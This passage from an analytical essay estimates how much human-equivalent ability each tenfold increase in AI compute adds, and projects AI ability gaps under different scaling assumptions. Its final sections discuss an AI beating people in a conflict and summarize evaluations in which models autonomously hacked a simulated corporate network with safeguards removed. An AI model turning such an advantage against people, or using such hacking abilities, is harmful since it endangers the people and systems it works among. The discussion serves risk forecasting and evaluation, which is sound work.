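The two benchmarks compared earlier give even lower figures. Going from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the odds of success by 81. At the Llama rate, ten times the training compute multiplies the odds by 6.6 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.1 on WeirdML, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes 2.3 orders of magnitude more compute on ARC-AGI and about 6 on WeirdML. If that improvement is worth 50 IQ points on each benchmark, ten times the compute adds 21 points on ARC-AGI and 8 on WeirdML, or 1.4 and 0.6 SDs. Two benchmarks can't establish a new average, and the Llama models are old, but these figures are much closer to Greenblatt's than to the defender's.

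### Checks against newer models

The most direct check is to give AI an IQ test. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project does this with questions that have never been online, so models can't have memorized the answers. The best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that is a gain of 1.0 to 1.3 SDs for each tenfold increase, or 0.7 to 0.9 SDs if it grew 35-fold a year.

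Comparing two models from the same family avoids relying on changes over time. On the TrackingAI test, the Opus version of Claude 5 scored 130 and the Sonnet version 113. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token. If price and training data are both proportional to model size, Opus took about 6 times as much compute to train, or 0.8 orders of magnitude more. The 17-point difference then implies about 21 points, or 1.4 SDs, per order of magnitude. At 50 points per order of magnitude, Opus would have been 40 points ahead. But Anthropic may have trained Sonnet to imitate a larger model, which would make it unusually good for its size.

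On a virology benchmark that ranks models among human experts, GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, was at the 43rd percentile, and o3, released in April 2025, was at the 94th. That is a gain of 1.7 SDs, or about 1.2 SDs a year. A commenter calculated 0.9 SDs a year by dating GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the slope is again close to 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

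Task length is harder to convert to SDs. One wild guess, from the discussion of Greenblatt's post, is that each doubling of an AI system's time horizon is like gaining 0.7 SDs among software engineers. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* found that task length grew fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, for every tenfold increase in training compute. On that guess, ten times the compute would add 1.6 SDs. Among GPT models alone, task length grew 3.2-fold for the same increase in compute, which would add 1.2 SDs.

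Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. At 0.7 SDs per doubling, that is 2.3 SDs a year, about twice the rate on the IQ test. Either AI has improved faster at software than at IQ puzzles, or a doubling is worth less than 0.7 SDs now that the tasks are much longer, or both.

### Correcting the estimate from brain size

The extrapolation from brain size gave about 6 SDs of IQ for a brain ten times larger. That figure applies to training compute only if such a brain is like a model trained with ten times the compute, and Greenblatt gives two reasons why it may be like a model trained with more than that.

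Developers increase training data along with model size, so ten times the compute trains a model only about three times larger. That is half an order of magnitude, so the gain is 3 SDs instead of the 6 expected from a model ten times larger.

The other is the number of connections. Each neuron in a larger brain has more neurons to connect to, so it may have more synapses. Human neurons do seem to have more synapses than chimpanzee neurons. If the number of synapses grew as the square of brain size, a 12 percent larger brain would have 25 percent more synapses, and a tenfold increase in synapses would again add only 3 SDs.

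Greenblatt also considers a case halfway between, in which a 12 percent larger brain has 19 percent more synapses. A factor of ten takes about 13.5 increases of 19 percent, and each adds 0.3 SDs, so the total is 4 SDs, not the 5 he gives. If the halfway case is right and data has to grow as well, the slope falls to about 2 SDs, the bottom of his overall range of 2 to 6 for the brain evidence.

He doesn't apply the full correction for data when the gains come from better algorithms. A brain ten times larger also does ten times as much computation whenever it thinks, whereas ten times the training compute gives a model that needs only about three times as much. He thinks 4 to 5 SDs is a better estimate in that case.

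The blogger tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, also worked from brains to compute and got a similar figure:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex varies among people with an SD of up to 17 percent.
2. Brain volume accounts for at least 5 percent of the variation in intelligence.
3. If neurons were the only cause of differences in intelligence, their number would have to vary 4.47 times as much, with an SD of 76 percent.
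4. The most intelligent of 10 billion people should be about 6.5 SDs above the median. That person would have the equivalent of 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about 6 times, the median number of neurons.
5. A model 6 times larger takes about 36 times the compute to train, or roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude.

The slope is therefore about 4 SDs per order of magnitude. But tickybob adds 76 percent of the median for every SD, which assumes that ability rises linearly with the number of neurons. If returns are logarithmic, each SD instead multiplies the number of neurons by a constant factor. With the same inputs, reaching 6.5 SDs then takes 96 times as many neurons and about 9,000 times the compute, and the slope drops to 1.6 SDs per order of magnitude. We can't tell from brain-size data which version is right, because real brains vary too little in size.

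### The slopes side by side

The table gives each estimate in SDs of human ability per tenfold increase in compute. For estimates originally given as progress per year, the lower figure assumes that effective compute grows 35-fold a year, and the higher figure assumes that it grows tenfold.

| Evidence | SDs | IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | 0.8 to 1.2 | 12 to 18 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on contests (reinforcement learning only) | about 1 | 15 |
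| TrackingAI's IQ test, 2024 to 2026 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 10 to 20 |
| Virology benchmark, 2023 to 2025 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 12 to 18 |
| Claude 5, Opus and Sonnet | about 1.4 | 21 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 30 to 60 |
| **Greenblatt's overall estimate** | **1.2** | **18** |
| Widths of benchmark curves, the defender's figures | 1.7 to 6.7 | 25 to 100 |
| Widths of two benchmark curves, Llama rate | 0.6 to 1.4 | 8 to 21 |
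| Brain size, no correction | 6 | 90 |
| Brain size, corrected for data or synapses | 3 to 4 | 45 to 60 |
| tickybob, linear returns | about 4 | 63 |
| tickybob, logarithmic returns | 1.6 | 25 |

The five estimates from language models' scores on human tests are all close to 1 SD. They aren't independent, since several involve the same OpenAI models and most rely on rough guesses about compute. Still, they cover different subjects and years, and none is close to 3 SD.

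The SDs in different rows also describe different populations, with graduate school applicants used for the GRE, virologists for the virology benchmark and the general public for IQ. Greenblatt admits that he estimates SDs within a profession from exams taken by much broader groups. Ability usually varies less within a profession than among the public, so the same improvement may equal more SDs within a profession.

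### Why brains give higher figures

Some of the gap between the brain estimates and the AI estimates probably exists because the brain estimates are too high. They are calculated as if brain size caused its whole correlation with IQ, but other causes may explain part of it. If only half of the correlation is causal, the corrected figure of 3 SDs falls to 1.5, which is close to the AI estimates.

The rest of the gap could be real. Brains learn from far less data than language models do, and a better learner may gain more from each increase in size. Greenblatt expects the returns in AI to move toward those in the brain as AI improves, at least once it is well above the human level. This is one reason he chose 1.2 SDs when most of his evidence from AI pointed to 1. If he is right, the slope will get steeper and a forecast based on today's models will be too low. The scores through 2026 don't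 clearly show this happening, except perhaps for the faster growth in time horizons.

The slopes also imply that people differ widely in effective compute. Nearly everyone is within 3 SDs of the average, a range of 90 IQ points. At 50 points per order of magnitude, that range corresponds to almost two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and at 1.2 SDs (18 points) it corresponds to five. Raw computation can't account for most of that difference, because brain volume varies less than twofold, which is the source of the puzzle in *scaling laws vs individual differences*.

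The defender suggests that some brains learn more efficiently, or that IQ depends on a small fraction of the neurons. Most of the brain handles things like vision and movement, and the part available for abstract reasoning might vary much more from person to person than the whole brain does. Either way, "ten times the compute" describes how much more compute an AI developer would need to match a difference between two people, not how their brains differ.

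### How uneven abilities distort the comparison

An IQ score is a useful summary of a person's abilities because they tend to go together. Someone who is good at verbal puzzles is usually good at visual ones. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI doesn't follow this pattern. They expect it to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and they reject the idea that AI moves along a single line, catching up with people and then passing them.

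Uneven ability can make progress look slower than it is. Imagine a test that is half verbal and half visual, on which an average person gets 50 percent and each question follows the typical 50-point curve. An AI system performs like someone with an IQ of 140 on the verbal half, where it gets 97 percent, and like someone with an IQ of 60 on the visual half, where it gets 3 percent. Its total is 50 percent, which corresponds to an IQ of 100. If it improves by 15 IQ points on both halves, its total rises to only about 55 percent, which corresponds to an IQ of 102, because the verbal half has almost no room for improvement and the visual half is still mostly too hard.

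Real tests include questions of varying difficulty, which reduces the distortion, but the defender still thinks it is large enough to treat the TrackingAI slope as a lower bound. That is reasonable for measuring how fast an AI system's average ability is rising. The slower figure may be more useful for predicting when AI can do a whole job, because a job usually requires the weak skills as well as the strong ones.

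Contest scores in mathematics and programming probably overstate how fast AI is improving at other tasks, because developers put a lot of reinforcement learning into those two subjects, where a computer can check the answers.

### What IQ can mean for a machine

An IQ of 130 is higher than that of about 98 percent of people. By the same rule, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, so there aren't enough people to check what such a score looks like. The defender found good data only for IQs between about 70 and 145. Greenblatt suspects that human variation can't extend beyond 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, even in principle.

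Test publishers scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve, as a commenter reminded tickybob, so the curve is also little evidence of how the underlying abilities are distributed. If intelligence depends on several factors multiplied together, such as the number of neurons and the quality of their connections, the underlying abilities could be much more spread out at the top than IQ scores are. The difference in ability between 145 and 160 might then be larger than the difference between 100 and 115.

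Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader version of this objection. To say whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. To say that one system is twice as capable as another, we also need a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability meets even the first requirement, because each measures something related to capability, and equal gains on the measure may not be equal gains in capability.

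IQ has no true zero, so an AI with an IQ of 200 wouldn't be twice as intelligent as an average person. Whether equal differences in IQ are equal improvements is partly a matter of definition. One workable definition treats improvements as equal if they multiply the odds of solving a problem by the same factor. On a typical test question, a 50-point increase in IQ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 81, and we can apply the same rule to problems that no person can solve.

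By that definition, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 5 if it adds Greenblatt's 18 points, and by 81 if it adds the defender's 50. Researchers could test which estimate is closer by giving the same unpublished questions to a large group of people and to AI models trained with different amounts of compute, then comparing the widths of the curves. As far as the defender could find in August 2026, nobody had properly run this test.

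## How large a gap does each pattern predict?

To predict the gap, a forecaster multiplies the ability gained from each order of magnitude of effective compute by the number of orders of magnitude AI developers can still add. If recent growth continues, they will add about five by 2030 or 2031. That would add 75 to 90 IQ points at the slope language models have shown on human tests, and 250 points at the slope that the defender of the logarithmic scale proposed. Growth after that depends on when money, chips, data and ideas run out, and on how much AI systems speed up AI research.

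### How fast effective compute is growing

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, so their growth rates multiply too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Together, these rates make effective compute grow 30-fold a year, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. Other estimates are lower:

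| Estimate | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | 3.75 times a year | 3 times | 11 times |
| Redwood Research | 3.5 times a year | 4.5 times | 16 times |
| Safety Report, with Ho and colleagues | 5 times a year | 6 times | 30 times |

The middle row comes from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), in which Ryan Greenblatt expected training compute to grow more slowly than before. Part of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, and he doubted that runs would keep getting longer.

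Ho and colleagues could not observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimated it from the rise in leading models' ability that growth in training compute could not explain, which was about 0.30 units a year. Within the Llama families, ten times the compute added 0.39 units. The unexplained gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by about six each year, or 0.77 orders of magnitude. The estimate is fourfold a year using the Llama 2 slope and twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 slope, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

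So the slope and the supply aren't independent. If each order of magnitude adds a lot of ability, fewer are needed to explain recent progress. A forecaster who combines a steep slope with a high estimate of algorithmic progress may count the same progress twice.

Small experiments give a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains made training 44 times more efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. But their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, and some methods help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates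 this with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might save 10 percent of the compute at 10^20 operations and make training four times more efficient at 10^25.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest the opposite. Kaplan disclosed that most 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 operations to train, and wrote that most of the recent gains in ability came from algorithms. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" allows exceptions, and guesses that the largest models used about three times as much compute.

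Even so, the old slope makes Anthropic's progress hard to explain. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to 179 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that rise takes about 5.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If Fable 5.2 used ten times as much training compute as 3.5 Sonnet, better algorithms had to supply the other 4.5 in about two and a half years, or more than sixtyfold a year. That is above the top of Ho and colleagues' range. More likely, reinforcement learning made the slope steeper, and 9 points is too low for current models.

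### Where the supply runs out

Spending is the easiest source to increase quickly, and probably the first to run out. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If that spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $10 trillion in four years, roughly a tenth of world economic output. Data centers already use around 1 percent of the world's electricity, so they can grow by at most about two orders of magnitude without an enormous expansion of power supply.

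Chip factories may be a bottleneck sooner. Greenblatt estimated in May 2025 that AI chips used about 15 percent of chip factory capacity. AI chip production could therefore grow less than sevenfold before it exceeded the industry's existing capacity. He expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2029, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

Chips can also become more efficient. The defender of the logarithmic scale estimates that processors are about five orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must release to erase a bit of information. Silicon chips would probably stop improving well before reaching it. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go further, but nobody has built one that could train a large model.

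Nobody knows how much better algorithms can get. The defender would be surprised if much more than five orders of magnitude of improvement remained. MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison with human learning suggests that at least five remain.

| Source | Recent growth | Orders of magnitude left | Years to use them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and power | 2.6 to 4 times a year | about 2 | 3 to 5 |
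| Better chips | 1.35 to 1.5 times a year | at most 5 | 28 to 38 |
| Better algorithms | 3 to 6 times a year | perhaps 5 | 6 to 10 |

These add up to about 12 orders of magnitude, but the growth wouldn't be steady. By the late 2030s, better chips would be the only source still growing, and at the defender's slope they would add only about 7 IQ points a year.

Training data also has to grow, about threefold for each tenfold increase in compute. According to one forecast, there are plausibly 200 trillion tokens of unique text, enough to train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations in 2031, although its ratio of data to model size would be a quarter of the ideal. That much compute is about 3.3 orders of magnitude more than 10^26 operations. To use even more, developers would need to generate data or find ways for models to learn more from the same text.

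The defender thinks data will be the hardest part, because human writing contains few good examples of better-than-human thinking. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can generate problems and check its answers, but in geology or urban planning, new data often requires experiments or observations, which take time however fast the computer is.

### From IQ 100 to IQ 1,000

The defender wrote the August 2026 post partly to test claims about AI systems with IQs in the thousands. At 50 points per order of magnitude, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute and about nine more of training data. At tenfold growth a year, the compute growth would take 18 years. But the sources in the table supply only about 12 of the 18 orders of magnitude, so growth would stop about six short.

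The defender expects AI to have an IQ of roughly 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, unless AI research speeds up a lot. AI is most likely to reach that range in mathematics and programming, with less impressive results where good data is scarce.

There would still be a ceiling if civilization expanded into space. The defender estimates that a swarm of computers using all of the sun's power could do about 25 orders of magnitude more computation than today's AI chips, which is worth 1,250 IQ points. After allowing for better algorithms, reversible computing and quantum computing, the defender puts the highest possible IQ in the solar system at around 2,000.

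Those allowances are generous. Going from an IQ of 130, the best score on TrackingAI's test, to 2,000 would take about 37 orders of magnitude more effective compute, 12 more than the swarm's hardware provides. Adding five orders of magnitude from better algorithms would raise the ceiling only to about 1,630. Building the swarm would also be slow, because lifting the material of Jupiter and the other giant planets out of their gravity would take all the energy the sun puts out over centuries.

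### The year after AI automates AI research

Greenblatt's forecast in Redwood Research's post on effective compute covers a shorter period. It begins when AI systems can do AI research almost without people, so that removing all but five or ten of a company's human researchers would slow progress by less than 5 percent. His median guess is that better software then increases effective compute by six orders of magnitude in a year, which is about five years of progress at the old rate of 15-fold a year.

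He assumes that the company starts with 20,000 copies of an AI system running at 50 times human speed, which together do the work of a million researchers. Each is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. For every order of magnitude, the number of copies triples, speed rises by a quarter and ability rises by 1.2 SDs. After six, the company has:

- about 20 million copies, each thinking 200 times faster than a person
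- the equivalent of 4 billion researchers working in parallel
- an ability 7.2 SDs higher than at the start, or about 6 SDs above the best people, since the systems start slightly below them

Greenblatt checked the last figure without using effective compute. If AI takes two years to go from the level of a typical employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs, then five years of progress would add two and a half such gaps, or 7.5 SDs. The estimate is lower if AI is already speeding up research during those two years, because they then contain more than two years of ordinary progress. If AI instead crosses the gap in one year while research runs three times as fast, the gap takes three years of ordinary progress, so five years of progress adds only 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs.

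### The projections under different slopes

The table applies four slopes to both forecasts. A slope of 15 points is typical of language models on human tests, 18 is Greenblatt's estimate, 50 is the defender's, and 90 comes from human brain size without correction. The IQ projections start from 130, except the one from 100 to 1,000.

| Projection | 15 points (1 SD) | 18 points (1.2 SDs) | 50 points (3.3 SDs) | 90 points (6 SDs) |
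|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 18 | 10 |
| IQ after 5 more orders of magnitude | 205 | 220 | 380 | 580 |
| IQ after 12 more, the rough limit on Earth | 310 | 346 | 730 | 1,210 |
| IQ at the defender's solar-system ceiling | 690 | 800 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| SDs above the best people after Greenblatt's year | 5 | 6 | 19 | 35 |

The estimates in the last column are probably too high, for the reasons given earlier. Without them, the estimates for Greenblatt's year still range from 5 to 19 SDs.

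The two forecasts are closer than you would expect from their slopes. In a profession of 2 million, someone 6 SDs above the best person is 11 SDs above the median, which would be an IQ of about 265 if the median were 100. The defender's range for the early 2030s starts at 300. Greenblatt expects a smaller gain from each order of magnitude but thinks automated research could supply six in a year.

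### Self-improvement under logarithmic returns

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do so faster. The defender argues that logarithmic returns make one much harder to produce. How much harder depends on the pattern of growth in effective compute. The table compares three patterns that all start at tenfold growth a year. Each entry is the number of orders of magnitude added since the start, and multiplying it by b, the ability gained per order of magnitude, gives the gain in ability.

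| Year | Exponential | Steadily accelerating | Blow-up in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

**Exponential growth** turns into a straight line, so ability rises by the same amount every year.

**Steadily accelerating growth** still curves upward on a logarithmic scale. If growth starts at one order of magnitude per year and the rate rises by half an order of magnitude per year every year, effective compute grows by t + t²/4 orders of magnitude after t years. This is faster than any exponential, but ability grows only quadratically.

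**A finite-time blow-up** remains a blow-up, because the logarithm of infinity is infinite. It happens if the growth rate of effective compute, C, rises as a power of C itself:

dC/dt = k × C^(1 + ε)

where k and ε are positive constants. In the last column, ε is about 0.11, so each tenfold increase in C raises its growth rate by 28 percent. The orders of magnitude added after t years are −9.2 × log₁₀(1 − t/4), which goes to infinity as t approaches 4.

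No physical process can follow that curve to the end. Less than three days before the end of year 4, it passes 25 orders of magnitude, the defender's estimate of what the sun could power. Training runs and experiments take time, so growth would have to fall below the curve long before then. But for the first three years the curve is almost the same as steady acceleration, and both add over five orders of magnitude in that time, so ruling out infinity does not rule out a very large gain.

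Logarithmic returns don't by themselves stop the loop either. If the growth rate of effective compute is proportional to the ability of the AI systems doing the research, then ability rises at a rate proportional to itself. This is exponential growth, even though ability is only the logarithm of compute.

The loop can stop because improvements get harder to find. Suppose ability starts at 100 and rises by 50 with each order of magnitude of improvement, and each order of magnitude is twice as hard to find as the last. Ability goes 100, 150, 200, 250, and difficulty goes 1, 2, 4, 8, so the speed of research (ability divided by difficulty) falls from 100 to 75, 50 and 31. However, this example leaves out that more efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers.

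Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models both effects for a company with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if two things improve fast enough:

- **Efficiency** is how much research a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform. If it improves too slowly, the company runs short of AI researchers.
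- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If it improves too slowly, the tasks that still need people hold everything up.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns to research are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. A value above 1 means that doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency or capability. In the model, if both values stay above 1, the technology grows to infinity in a finite time. But at 1.07, each doubling of past research speeds up progress by only about 5 percent. At 1.89, the highest central estimate in Tadepalli's comparison of published studies, the speedup would be 85 percent.

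When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws. He warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of draws, and existing estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten. The model also omits shortages of compute for experiments and training runs, which could stop an explosion even when both conditions hold.

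### Is progress already accelerating?

The Epoch index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so it should rise in a straight line over time if effective compute grows exponentially. An upward bend means that either effective compute is growing faster than before or each tenfold increase in it now adds more ability.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. If each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds the same amount of capability, effective compute that used to grow tenfold a year would now be growing a hundredfold.

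The doubling is uncertain. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

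In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping if the doubling is real. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Since researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, Cotra estimates that the speed-up now requires about 10 times as much labor, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. She warns that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

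Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The loop therefore depends partly on buying chips, which software alone can't speed up.

The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar one-time doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubling may be the same change a year later. In that case, a new training method made the line steeper once, and there is no reason to expect it to keep getting steeper. We can't yet tell from the data which explanation is right, but another doubling at a company that already trains reasoning models heavily would be much stronger evidence of a feedback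 loop.

### Does exponential cost rule out superintelligence?

Some writers conclude that superintelligence won't happen because further progress takes more and more resources. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that, because of the physical limits of computation, steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, which the world can't keep supplying. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* accepts that AI will soon improve its own algorithms, but expects shortages of energy and data to prevent an intelligence explosion.

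*Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* applies the argument to inference. If a model outperforms human experts but costs $1 billion for a day's work, it can't cause explosive progress.

Exponential cost limits how many orders of magnitude of compute developers can afford, but to rule out superintelligence, a critic also has to show that those orders of magnitude would add little ability. The 12 available on Earth would add 180 IQ points even at 15 points each. The energy shortage isn't close enough to prevent that much growth. Nautilus discusses a forecast that the most advanced models will run on 10 gigawatts by 2028, about 0.3 percent of the world's average electricity use.

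The cost of a given ability also falls. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a day's work that costs $1 billion would cost about $3 million after five years and $8,000 after ten, even without cheaper chips. This is a good answer to the claim that expensive systems will stay expensive, but it doesn't show that the next, more capable system will be cheap.

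An older version of the argument, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, treated one euro per 10^22 operations as a physical limit on price. At that price, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost €10,000, and one of 10^36 would cost €100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output. So even under that limit, the world could afford training runs several orders of magnitude larger than 10^26 operations.

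A reply to *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues that learning to think at the level of the most intelligent people takes at most 3 megawatt-hours of energy, about what a 20-watt human brain uses in 17 years. The reply prices this at $30, although at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it would be $300. Either way, human-level intelligence doesn't inherently require expensive amounts of energy. The brain is weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level, and the comparison leaves out the cost of discovering how to build something that learns as well as a brain does.

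The 2026 Claude models are more direct evidence, because they improved quickly without exponentially larger training runs. Their progress still required compute for research, and Anthropic's total spending on compute kept growing fourfold a year. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

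The cost argument also assumes that the slope stays the same. Ho and colleagues warn that better algorithms might change it, but their calculation doesn't include this possibility. Mixture of experts, in Davidson's invented example, would change it. If its benefit rises from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 4 over five orders of magnitude of compute, it adds another 0.56 orders of magnitude of effective compute and makes the slope about 11 percent steeper.

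A new paradigm could change the slope far more. If doubling compute improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today, the slope would be ten times as steep, and Greenblatt's 18 IQ points per order of magnitude would become 180. Returns would still be logarithmic, but two more orders of magnitude of compute would add 360 points. Nobody has shown that such a method exists, and nobody could predict one from today's scaling laws.

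## Would a modest gap in ability mean a modest gap in results?

A modest gap in ability can produce a large gap in results, but only on some tasks. Logarithmic returns describe how ability grows with resources such as compute. They don't describe how results grow with ability, so results can rise steeply even while ability rises slowly.

### From ability to success rates

Since 50 IQ points multiply the odds of success on a typical test question by 81, a gap of 100 points multiplies them by 81 × 81, or about 6,500. If the weaker of two minds completes a task 1 percent of the time (odds of 1:99), a mind 100 points ahead has odds of about 66:1 and completes it about 98 percent of the time.

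The effect of a gap depends heavily on how hard the task is:

| Gap in IQ points | Odds multiply by | Task the weaker mind does 50% of the time | Task it does 1% of the time | Task it does 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 71% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 30 | 14 | 93% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 50 | 81 | 98.8% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 100 | about 6,500 | 99.98% | 98.5% | 40% |

A gap in ability matters most on tasks that the weaker mind almost always fails and the stronger one can usually do. Both minds succeed on easy tasks and fail on hard enough ones. The defender of the logarithmic scale points out that tasks can be arbitrarily hard, so a mind 100 points ahead would still fail at many of them.

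At the rate language models have improved with compute so far, five more orders of magnitude of effective compute would add 75 to 90 IQ points. That gain would raise AI's success rate on such a task from 1 percent to between 88 and 96 percent.

These figures assume that every task has a curve of typical width. If the chance of success on a question rises from 10 to 90 percent over 70 points, a 100-point gap multiplies the odds by only about 530, which turns a 1 percent chance into 84 percent. Nobody has measured such curves far above the human range.

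### Facing a stronger opponent

Expected scores under the Elo system also depend on the difference between two players' ratings, not the ratio. A chess player rated 1200 should score about 76 percent against one rated 1000, and so should a player rated 2800 against one rated 2600, although the higher rating exceeds the lower by 20 percent in the first case and only 8 percent in the second.

If a contest works like a test question whose difficulty equals the opponent's ability, 100 IQ points correspond to about 1,500 Elo points, roughly the gap between the best human chess player ever and an ordinary amateur. The defender concludes that an AI system 100 IQ points ahead of people could reliably beat them in a conflict if it could steer the conflict toward problems that it can solve and they can't.

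That condition matters because a large enough head start can make up for a large difference in skill. Chess players start with the same pieces, but an AI system might start a conflict with no money, machines or allies.

### A threshold in a hacking test

Tests of AI hacking show how sharply success can change from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

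No model had completed an easier test until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That test was an attack on a weakly defended network with a planted way in, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

Zero Energy has no planted weakness. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's computers. To do so, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

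The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies to its public versions.
- The network had automated defenses, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
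- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

The results therefore don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company unnoticed. But GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantages and still failed, so the easy conditions don't explain the difference between the models. The institute does say that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

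One model can succeed every time where another always fails without an enormous gap in ability between them. A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 78 percent. If Sol also failed 12 out of 12, its true rate could have been as high as 22 percent. Going from 22 to 78 percent multiplies the odds of success by about 12, which corresponds to a difference of fewer than 30 IQ points on a typical question. The real gap may be much larger, but 12 runs are too few to tell.

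The same change of model made less difference elsewhere. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's evaluation, includes a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | no estimate |

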